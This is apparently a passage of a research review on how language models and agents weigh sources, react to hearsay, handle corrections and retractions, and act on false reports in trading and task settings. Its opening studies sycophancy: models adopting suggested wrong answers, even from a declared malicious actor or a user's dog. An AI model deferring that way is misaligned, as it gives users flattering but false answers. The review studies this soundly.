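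Both models chose an option less often when the prompt rejected it directly, for example by saying that a professor "thinks the answer is not (X)". They did not avoid an option when the source suggesting it had a very low stated accuracy. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" made them slightly more likely to choose that option, by an average of 0.44 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 61 per cent. A suggestion from the user's dog had a much larger effect, enough to raise it from 50 to about 90 per cent.

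Training may explain part of this. If developers reward a model whenever it adopts a suggestion, the reward raises the odds of the suggested answer by a similar factor no matter who made the suggestion. Guo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny model trained on artificial data. The model learned to follow a source that carried no information. They did not have the training records for Qwen and Gemma, so they could not check whether the same thing happened in those models.

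Larger models do respond to a source's stated accuracy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions that the models had answered correctly. They attributed a plausible wrong answer to a source with a stated accuracy record, and the models adopted that answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. The experiment had no Bayesian benchmark, so it shows that the models adjusted in the right direction but not that they adjusted by the right amount.

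Shapira and colleagues also show that a model can rarely give in to suggestions without being good at judging which ones to trust. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 per cent and 98 per cent. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 was misled less often mainly because it adopted fewer suggestions of any kind. Instructions meant to make the models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept good information.

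### Knowing which source is better, and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) examined whether models that ignore reliability can't tell which source is more reliable, or can tell but don't use that information. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which reports conflict, for example about where an object is, and ran them on 13 models. In the central test, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

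If the scenario has two possible answers and nothing else favours either, a source that is right half the time adds no information. A model should therefore choose the answer given by the more accurate source, and swapping the two sources' records should change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct choice for these scenarios.

The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last four columns show how many percentage points the models' choices shifted, in either direction, when the researchers changed only one feature.

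| Model | Identified the better source | Track records swapped | Reports from separate records instead of one | Timing of events | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 52 | 44 |
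| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 44 | 8 |

All seven models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but some hardly used that knowledge. A report's position in the text affected Qwen3.5-27B's choice far more than the reliability of its source did, even though position is no reason to believe a report more or less. Asking an agent which of its sources is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether it relies on that source.

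The quality of the current evidence had little effect on any model. When a photograph or log was missing part of the label identifying what it referred to, the models' choices shifted by 1 to 15 points.

A score of 100 doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol gives track records the right weight, because a model that gave the better source a 51 per cent chance of being right would make the same choices as one that gave it an 88 per cent chance.

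Changing the prompt reduced the neglect in some models. Across all 500 scenarios, restating the facts about each source in plain prose raised the effect of a swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Listing the same facts source by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with every prompt. The original prompt had already contained these facts, and the two larger models had been able to identify them when asked.

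### "Someone said that"

Most reports come with no track record, and their wording is the only hint of how reliable they are. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured the effect of changing one phrase. Each item described a situation, a statement that might be true of it, and a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and access method on 120 or 240 situations each.

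Every model moved in the right direction after the plain version, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. The hearsay version reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 cases, by 2 to 9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, run through OpenAI's coding tool, the average movement fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points, so hearsay had about 79 per cent of the effect of an established fact. For Qwen3-8B, hearsay had about 89 per cent of the effect.

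The models do not seem to have applied these modest average discounts consistently. A consistent discount would make movements smaller without reversing them, but under the hearsay wording the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9 to 12 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16 to 22 per cent with OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo-2 also cut its response to supporting sentences from 14 points to 5 but did not cut its response to undermining ones.

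The data record only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader, so we don't know whether 79 per cent is too much or too little, and Jhang makes no claim about the right size. The measured size also depends on how the question is asked. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's average movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points on the same evidence. A tester comparing a model's movement with a benchmark therefore has to decide first how to ask the question, and then ask it the same way throughout.

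### The same estimate, held more or less firmly

Two agents can give the same estimate but respond differently to new evidence. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both should put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. After one more head, the first should move to 60 per cent and the second to only 51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They measured how firmly a model holds an estimate by the number of new observations needed to balance the old evidence.

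In one experiment, nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters saw either a sequence of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. The sequence and the summary contain the same information about the coin, so the estimate from the first 64 tosses should count for 64 observations either way. Depending on the model and the question, it counted for 20 to 53 observations with the sequence and 9 to 151 with the summary.

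Under the weight formula, 16 new tosses should get a weight of about 0.2 against 64 old ones. A model that treats the old evidence as worth 9 tosses gives the new ones a weight of 0.64, and a model that treats it as worth 151 gives them about 0.1. The same kind of prompt can therefore lead one model to overweight new evidence and another to underweight it. Larger models' implied counts for the old evidence were on average no closer to 64 than those of smaller models. Because the errors went in both directions, no single adjustment would fix them. When an agent compresses its notes into a summary, it may also change how much later evidence shifts its estimate, without changing the current estimate.

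The problem largely went away when models reasoned in writing before they answered. Three of the open models then wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave the 64 observations the weight of between 58 and 67, whether they saw a summary or the full sequence. Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were close to 64 for both forms, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73 per cent as much weight as the full sequence.

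Li and colleagues also varied a source's reliability. The source reported a coin's chance of heads, and the prompt described its earlier reports as accurate either 95 or 55 per cent of the time. If an inaccurate report carries no information, a report of 75 per cent heads should lead to an estimate of 74 per cent from the better source and 64 per cent from the worse one. The model should also drop the worse source's figure sooner when the tosses contradict it. Only one of the six models tested this way, Qwen3-32B, both discounted the worse source and dropped its figure after contrary evidence. But it discounted too little, responding to the worse source's figure 82 per cent as strongly as if it were certainly true, when 55 per cent would have been right. After 16 new tosses, the worse source's figure kept 45 per cent of its influence, and the better source's kept 83 per cent.

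When using official statistics, an agent should adopt an efficient first release in full but drop it readily when the next one arrives. A test that measures only the agent's current estimate can't show whether it would drop the first release.

### Repeated reports from one origin

Several models in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios could distinguish copied reports from independent evidence when the prompt explained where each report came from. Repeating one report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same record moved them by 6. When the second speaker relied on a separate record, the choices moved by a further 59 points. Switching from the same record to a separate one moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, but by only 1 point in the differently arranged scenarios in the table above.

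The tests above don't show how much each extra report should count. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built cases with an exact answer. In each case, two sources each issued three reports on a question with two possible answers, and every report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The cases differed in how far reports from the same source shared their errors, from fully independent reports to exact copies.

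Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are copies. If the errors are partly correlated, the reports count as something in between, such as 1.70 reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. Starting from even odds, one report justifies a probability of 65 per cent, and three independent reports justify 86 per cent.

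Shao and colleagues ran 2,976 such cases on four commercial models and gave the models all the information needed to work out the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exact, counting three agreeing reports as 1.70 independent reports at one of the two middle levels and about 1.27 at the other. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports, which would put its probability at 86 per cent when the correct figure is 65 per cent. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, counting three agreeing reports as less than one independent report and staying close to the starting odds.

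The two accurate models reasoned before answering, while the researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from the strength of the models and how much from reasoning. The prompts also included the correlation, which an agent reading the news would not be given.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction precisely, so they discarded good evidence when the reports were independent, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Haiku less accurate when the reports were independent, but it helped when they were copies. A blanket rule against repetition is therefore no safer than discounting all preliminary figures.

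Small models can go wrong even when the prompt labels every copy. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini ordinary training on examples of such problems. They then passed one observation through eight relays, each quoting the model's own previous score. The correct answer never changed, but the models' log-odds drifted by an average of about 1, enough to move a probability of 50 per cent to 73 or 27 per cent. In matched pairs of reports that differed only in whether the second was a copy or a new observation, the models' responses differed by only about 3 to 7 per cent of the correct amount. An agent that rereads its own summaries could have the same problem even if no other outlet repeats the story.

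### Updates after real news

Tests with coins and invented sources allow an exact benchmark, but they are far from the reports that an agent reads. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used real forecasting questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each gave a forecast before and after reading the news. The researchers compared each change with the change in the website's combined forecast over the same period.

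When the models stated their confidence as a number, they matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 22 to 35 per cent of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond much too weakly to new information.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper reports how far the models' changes were from the human ones, but not the average size of either, so it is unclear whether the models moved too little or moved in the wrong cases. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't make a change as small as a person's move from 60 to 62 per cent. They had to move a whole step or not at all, and not moving counted as a mismatch. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model's agreement rose from 34 to 49 per cent. The larger models still chose "unchanged"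 too often, which is consistent with a weak response.

The human forecasts are an imperfect benchmark. The researchers found each news item by searching for articles published in the week before someone commented on a question, so the forecasters may have reacted to a different article or already known the news.

Giving the models all the earlier news as well as the latest item did not help. In the direct version of the question, the best model's agreement fell from 49 to 44 per cent, and the larger models' answers more often indicated a change when the human forecast had stayed the same. Agents that collect every update on a developing story and read them all together may have the same problem.

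### How a model can react too little and too much

EvolveCast seems to show models that ignore evidence, while the dog experiment shows models that accept reports from almost anyone. These results are compatible because a model's average response to reports is separate from how much that response depends on the source's reliability. In the first table, Gemma's choices barely changed with the source's accuracy. An experimenter who tested it only with sources that are right 95 per cent of the time would conclude that it underweights reports, and one who used only sources that guess would conclude that it overweights them. Telling such a model to be more sceptical would improve how it handles bad sources but worsen how it handles good ones.

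News articles are often informative, so a model whose response varies too little with the strength of the evidence would tend to underreact to them. This could explain the EvolveCast result, though nobody has tested it on the same models and questions. Models can also underreact because they give the old estimate too much weight, as some of Li and colleagues' models did.

The most striking failures come from small open models. Guo and colleagues used models of about two billion parameters because they needed hundreds of written-out answers to each question, and they say they don't know whether much larger models behave the same way. The EvolveCast and relay results also come from models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The strongest models did far better in some tests, especially when the prompt supplied all the numbers and the model could work through them. But GPT-5.4 almost always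 identified the source with the better record and almost never used that information in its choices, and Li and colleagues found no steady improvement with size, up to 397 billion parameters.

All of these experiments also make reliability easier to judge than it is for a first report, because they describe it with a percentage, a count of past successes, a stated origin or a phrase such as "someone said". A source that is "correct 75 per cent of the time" has a known likelihood ratio if its errors are random. The label "preliminary" gives no such ratio, and early growth figures in the United Kingdom and the United States both carry it even though their revision records justify different weights.

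A model could pass every test described here and still mishandle the label "preliminary", either by discounting every figure that carries it or by ignoring it. To check for this, an experimenter would have to keep the label the same and vary how figures with that label have been revised in the past.

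## Experiments on what agents do before and after a correction

A language model that misjudges a report in a quiz gives a wrong answer or probability, but an agent that makes the same mistake may place an order or edit a file, and a later correction doesn't cancel the order. In 2026, several research groups tested how agents act on uncertain or wrong reports and how they respond to corrections.

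### Selling on one unsourced report

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three models the same small trading decision many times. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each held 300 shares in a large US company and saw the stock's recent prices. Half the prompts also contained a single unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer with an order to buy, sell or hold.

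Luna never traded without the report and sold in 77 per cent of cases with it. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the report, but they also traded on prices alone, so the report's effect on them is harder to state as one number. Without a report, for instance, DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of the cases in which the price had just dropped by 6 per cent and the position was already losing money. When the models sold on the report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

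Selling may be reasonable, since an investigation is bad news for a company and the experiment doesn't establish how often such reports prove true. The worry is that the orders depended so little on anything besides the report. The case for selling on a report weakens as the price falls, as it did in the United Airlines episode, but DeepSeek and Gemini sold whether the shares had just lost or gained 6 per cent. A larger fall might have changed their orders, but the experiment did not include one.

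Luna was more careful with some other reports. Two of these, false reports of explosions at the White House and the Pentagon, had moved real markets. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases involving them, and in 307 of those it wrote that the item needed confirmation. DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of the same cases. But Luna sold every time on a false company press release, and it usually sold on the report of an investigation, though that report named no source. So its caution did not depend simply on how well sourced a report was.

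One problem with replaying famous events is that a model may remember them. Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time when the White House report mentioned "the President", but only 28 per cent of the time when it named Barack Obama. In most of the replies to the Obama version where it did not sell, Gemini identified the 2013 hoax, so it probably remembered the event rather than judging the claim on its merits.

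### Many agents reading one feed

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how far the errors of many agents cancel out. The variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

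To estimate the second term, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and treated as error the part of each order that the gap between the price and the true value did not explain. The second term came to about half the variance of a single model, so averaging over any number of such agents would cut the typical error by at most about 30 per cent. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and pairs from the same company were not clearly more alike than other pairs. Both patterns are tentative because the experiment covered only seven models.

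In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, agreement between agents helped as long as their shared information was good. Each agent saw a noisy estimate of a share's true value, and as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 per cent to between 42 and 68 per cent, depending on the model. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some may have been following that instruction rather than believing the claim.

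Wang and Saxena simulated a market in a thinly traded share. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold at the rates measured in the first experiment rather than by calling a live model. Without agents, the false report of an investigation lowered the price by only 0.1 per cent. When agents followed DeepSeek's rates, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 92 per cent of runs with 200, and all runs with 300. The price recovered within minutes as other traders bought, but in the runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost about 5 per cent of their holdings.

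The owners also did badly when the news was true. In runs where the share really lost 8 per cent of its value, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value. Their owners finished 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who had kept their shares, because the agents all sold within a few minutes and many sold near the bottom. These agents had only the report and the recent prices, whereas the agents in the other simulation could see an estimate of what the share was worth, which gave them a reason to stop selling once it was cheap.

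Requiring agents to have a second source before acting removed the effect of the false report. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, as it might when one outlet copies another, the market still crashed in 88 per cent of runs. A fixed rule that froze trading after a sharp fall, without consulting the model, cut the average fall from 9.6 to 1.1 per cent.

### Wrong information compared with none

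In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does better with a bad source than with no source. Their agents used a search tool to answer questions that required facts from several pages, or to check claims. The researchers kept the prompt and the tool the same and changed only the text that the tool returned. In the table, question scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and claim scores are the percentage of claims judged correctly.

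| Task and model | Faithful results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

Every agent did worse with misleading results than with none. The low scores may not all come from misplaced trust, because an agent that kept searching until it used up its eight steps would also score badly.

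A single wrong result did much less harm. When only the first search returned a wrong result and later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its score with faithful results. This condition most closely resembles a first report that is later corrected, and the agent mostly recovered because it kept searching and better information was available.

Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it hedged more in its first step, so expressing doubt was not a reliable sign that an agent was being careful. Hard questions could have caused both the hedging and the failures, however. Accepting a result only if repeated searches agreed sometimes helped Qwen2.5-7B but harmed Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has a good answer to fall back on. These models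 date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Correct facts and bad moves

Even an agent with the right information can act badly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded which move the model favoured at many points in its written reasoning. For a smaller set of moves, they also asked it six questions about its current situation.

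The favoured move changed from a good one to a bad one in 161 instances, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. Of all 682 changes of favoured move, for better or worse, only 14 came with a change in whether any of the answers was right.

A model can have its location right and still fail to find the best route, so some of these changes may be ordinary planning mistakes. That is a weaker explanation for three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway. The experiment doesn't include corrections, but it gives a reason to doubt that an agent will act well merely because it can state the corrected facts.

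### The four steps after a correction

Suppose a purchasing agent has ordered replacement parts because of a report that a port has closed, and the harbour office then announces that the port is open. The agent first has to notice the announcement. It then has to revise its belief about the port and anything it inferred from the closure. Next, it has to change its plan, for example by dropping a second order due tomorrow. Finally, it has to repair what it has already done by cancelling the first order and correcting the false report with anyone it told.

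Information often continues to influence people's reasoning after they learn that it was false. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a cupboard in a burnt warehouse had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the flammable materials when they explained the fire. They did so less when the correction offered another cause, which suggests that a correction is easier to use when it includes a replacement explanation.

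In *Retractions: Updating from Complex Information*, the economists Duarte Gonçalves, Jonathan Libgober and Jack Willis found a similar effect using a task with an exact right answer. Participants estimated a hidden fact from draws of coloured balls, then learned that one earlier draw had carried no information. They changed their estimates by less than they should have, and by less than they did after a new draw with equivalent information. Retractions also took them longer to process. Participants had no emotional stake in the coloured balls, so some of the difficulty comes from the reasoning a retraction requires.

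### Noticing the correction

After an agent reads a file, the text in its working context stays the same even if someone edits the file. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested how this affects an agent's answers to 40 questions. The agent read a file containing a false detail, and the researchers corrected the file immediately afterwards. They then checked whether the agent's final answer matched the corrected file. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

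| Model | No warning | Warning that the file had changed | Agent had to view the change | Context updated automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Without a warning, the agents had no sign that anything had changed, so the fault lay with the software around the model. The warning fixed only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after the warning, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. GLM 5.2 chose when to reread, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a warning seems to be useful mainly when it leads the agent to reread the source.

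The automatic system was the most accurate and used less text than the other methods. It replaced small outdated passages with the current wording. For larger changes, it removed the passage and required the agent to read the file again. It did not update summaries, plans or decisions that the agent had already based on the old text. The test scored only the final answer, so it didn't measure those either.

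### Changing the belief

After an agent notices a retraction, it must work out what the remaining evidence supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters chose among three candidates. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. After the experimenter withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other versions of the task, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

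All the models chose correctly at first. After the retraction, they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 per cent of those where it should stay the same. Their typical mistake was to drop a conclusion that other evidence still supported, whereas people tend to keep using the withdrawn information. In some written explanations, the models treated the loss of priority as a disqualification and compared only the other two candidates.

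The pattern also appeared in two sets of logic problems, but in a test of tracking events over time, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change. Brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7 per cent figure to 74.5 per cent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points on average across the four tasks and slightly lowered accuracy on one set of logic problems.

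An agent that makes this mistake would handle routine data revisions badly. Suppose it expects a shortage because of a payroll figure and a supplier's order book, and the statistical agency then withdraws the payroll figure. The order book alone may still justify the forecast. If a test includes only cases where the answer should change, an agent that abandons its view at every retraction would score well. Park and colleagues used only open models of modest size, so their percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

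### Changing the plan

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete whole tasks after a correction. Fifteen open models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel, matching invoices and repairing software. Each task had two versions with the same end goal. In one, the agent had the final information from the start. In the other, it started with an outdated detail and received an explicit notice of the change when it first used that detail. Work based on the old detail failed.

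The models completed 129 of 360 attempts when they had the final information from the start and 97 of 360 when they received a correction. In 52 matched pairs, the model succeeded without the correction and failed with it, while the reverse happened in 20. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so some of these differences are due to chance, but the counts of 52 and 20 should have been roughly equal if the correction made no difference. The two best models each completed 22 of the 24 tasks with the final information from the start. With the correction, one completed 20 and the other 18.

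A failed task doesn't show which step went wrong. The agent may have overlooked the notice, misunderstood it or failed to redo a calculation. In most tasks, the reply with the notice still contained the old text, so the agent had to read the source again, as in the stale-file experiment.

The software tasks were an exception to the pattern. The correction arrived after the agent had begun editing, yet seven attempts went from failure to success and only one went from success to failure. The correction notice may have drawn the agents' attention to a rule they would otherwise have missed. Each version was attempted only once, so the result could also be luck.

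Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the same problem in records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement. The sample also excludes successful runs, in which agents are more likely to have acted on such evidence in time, so the figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

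### Repairing what was done

Several of these experiments do not require an agent to undo actions it took before a correction. The retraction questions and the stale-file test score only the agent's answer, and the trading experiments end without any correction. Zhu and colleagues state that their correction condition does not test whether an agent can undo such actions. Even their software agents only had to revise files they had not yet submitted. An agent could therefore pass all of these tests and still fail to cancel an order for parts that a correction had made unnecessary.

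*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing repair. The researchers used 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had saved a wrong entry. A second agent, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, then took over with the first agent's record of its actions. The researchers changed this record but left the wrong entry in the grid, and scored the next few entries that needed to be right. In 272 cases, these included the wrong entry, so a full score required the second agent to fix it.

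| Record given to the second agent | Scored entries that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| A note with no useful content added | 51% |
| A truthful note added, naming the mistake and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the first agent had entered the right value | 44% |

Both the truthful note and the rewritten record contained the right value, but only the note helped. The rewritten record gave the second agent no reason to return to an entry that seemed finished. A purchasing agent would be in the same position if someone changed its notes to "order cancelled" while the supplier was still preparing the parts. Truthfulness wasn't the only difference, because the note also came as a separate message and said that work remained. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the one entry the note named, and a third of the scored entries were still wrong at the end.

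This result is consistent with the success of automatic updates in the stale-file test. The file had already changed in that test, so updating the agent's context made it match the file, whereas rewriting the record in the grid task made it differ from the grid. Software that handles corrections can therefore safely replace an outdated fact in an agent's notes, but it should leave the record of the agent's past actions unchanged and add what still needs fixing.

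A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an earlier step had really taken effect. Agents continued tasks in simulated everyday apps after a message that the step had succeeded or failed. When the step had not taken effect, a false message of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45 to 28 per cent. When it had taken effect, a false message of failure lowered the share from 49 to 38 per cent. In tasks where the step had added a record to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of cases after a false message of failure, compared with 4 per cent after a true message of success. In a purchasing system, the same mistake would place an order twice. The failure message also said that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the repetition.

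An agent can avoid both errors by checking the current state before it acts again, but many don't. In another part of AGIBenchmark, an operation such as a refund or a booking returned an unclear status, and the agent could look up whether it had gone through. In 235 of 310 cases, the agent neither looked this up nor successfully retried the operation. In 116 of these cases the operation had not gone through, and all 116 attempts failed.

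## How AI assistants in use handle breaking news and new statistics

Most of the experiments described so far used reports that researchers had written or altered. Audits of commercial assistants use real news and the same search systems that customers use. They measure how often the answers are wrong but give weaker evidence about why.

### Questions about the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026 on questions drawn from each day's BBC News articles. Each day, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions for each of six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five possible answers and asked for one detail, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks. With web search on, the chatbots gave 12,600 answers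 and got 88.1 per cent right. Scores ranged from 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the questions, to 69 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

Those are good results for events reported only hours earlier, but accuracy was much lower under some conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Hindi | 79% | 89–91% in the other five languages |
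| No answer options (one day's questions) | 70–71% | 87% with options |
| Web search off (US and Canada questions) | 51–61% | 89–97% with search |
| False detail in the question (four chatbots, US and Canada questions) | 19–70% | 88–96% |

The result without answer options probably best reflects ordinary use, because an agent looking up a fact doesn't get a list that contains the right answer.

In Hindi, the chatbots often answered from English sources that gave different details. One BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, while English shipping reports gave 10 to 12 per cent. BBC Hindi also published more local stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The gap between Hindi and the other languages may be smaller for users in India, because Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, which may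 have made English results more likely.

The researchers wrote the questions with a false detail by changing one fact in a real story. For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine victims as six friends and three guides. In the altered question, they asked who was in the group of six survivors, and one wrong option repeated the description of the victims. A chatbot could score by finding the right answer or choosing "insufficient information". The researchers also recorded whether it detected the false detail.

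| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed most of the false details but still chose a wrong answer more than half the time. Grok 4 often found the right answer without pointing out the false detail, which is less useful to a user who goes on believing that detail. Each chatbot answered only 100 of these questions, and the false details were meant to be hard to spot, so the results don't show how often ordinary users are misled.

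Suzgun and colleagues also had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers in the main test by cause. The models classified 71.5 per cent as search failures, in which the search found either nothing useful or a source with different details. All three models gave the same cause in only 54.5 per cent of cases, so the causes are less certain than the error rate.

### Whether the right answers could change

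The answer key was the BBC article as it stood that day. If police named the wrong suspect in the morning, the BBC reported the name, and police corrected it that evening, a chatbot that repeated the wrong name would score a point and one that gave the corrected name would not. A test like this therefore can't detect when a chatbot believes a wrong first report, and may even reward it for doing so.

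Many of the questions did not have this problem. One asked when a district of Ankara had become separate from its neighbour, which later reporting is unlikely to change. But another asked how many detainees had been moved from Syria to Iraq so far, and a chatbot that found a newer article could have given a higher, more current total. Almost a third of the errors involved a source whose details differed from the BBC's. Some of those sources may have been more up to date, since the category means only that the details differed.

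The researchers corrected four entries in the key, but only to fix mistakes in how the questions were written, such as two options with identical text. Their data is public, so someone could rescore the same answers against the latest version of each article. The difference between the two scores would show how much corrections to the articles matter.

### What journalists counted as a problem

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a broader audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in late May and early June 2025.

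The journalists looked for five kinds of problem:

- wrong facts or altered quotations
- claims that the cited source did not support, or missing sources
- opinion presented as fact
- views or value judgements that the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting
- too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer

They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. That figure, which press coverage often leads with, includes problems other than inaccuracy. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31 per cent of answers, accuracy in 20 per cent and context in 14 per cent, and one answer could have several problems.

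This explains much of the gap between the 45 per cent here and the 12 per cent of wrong answers in the BBC News test. The chatbots in that test were also newer, and they only had to pick one detail from a list.

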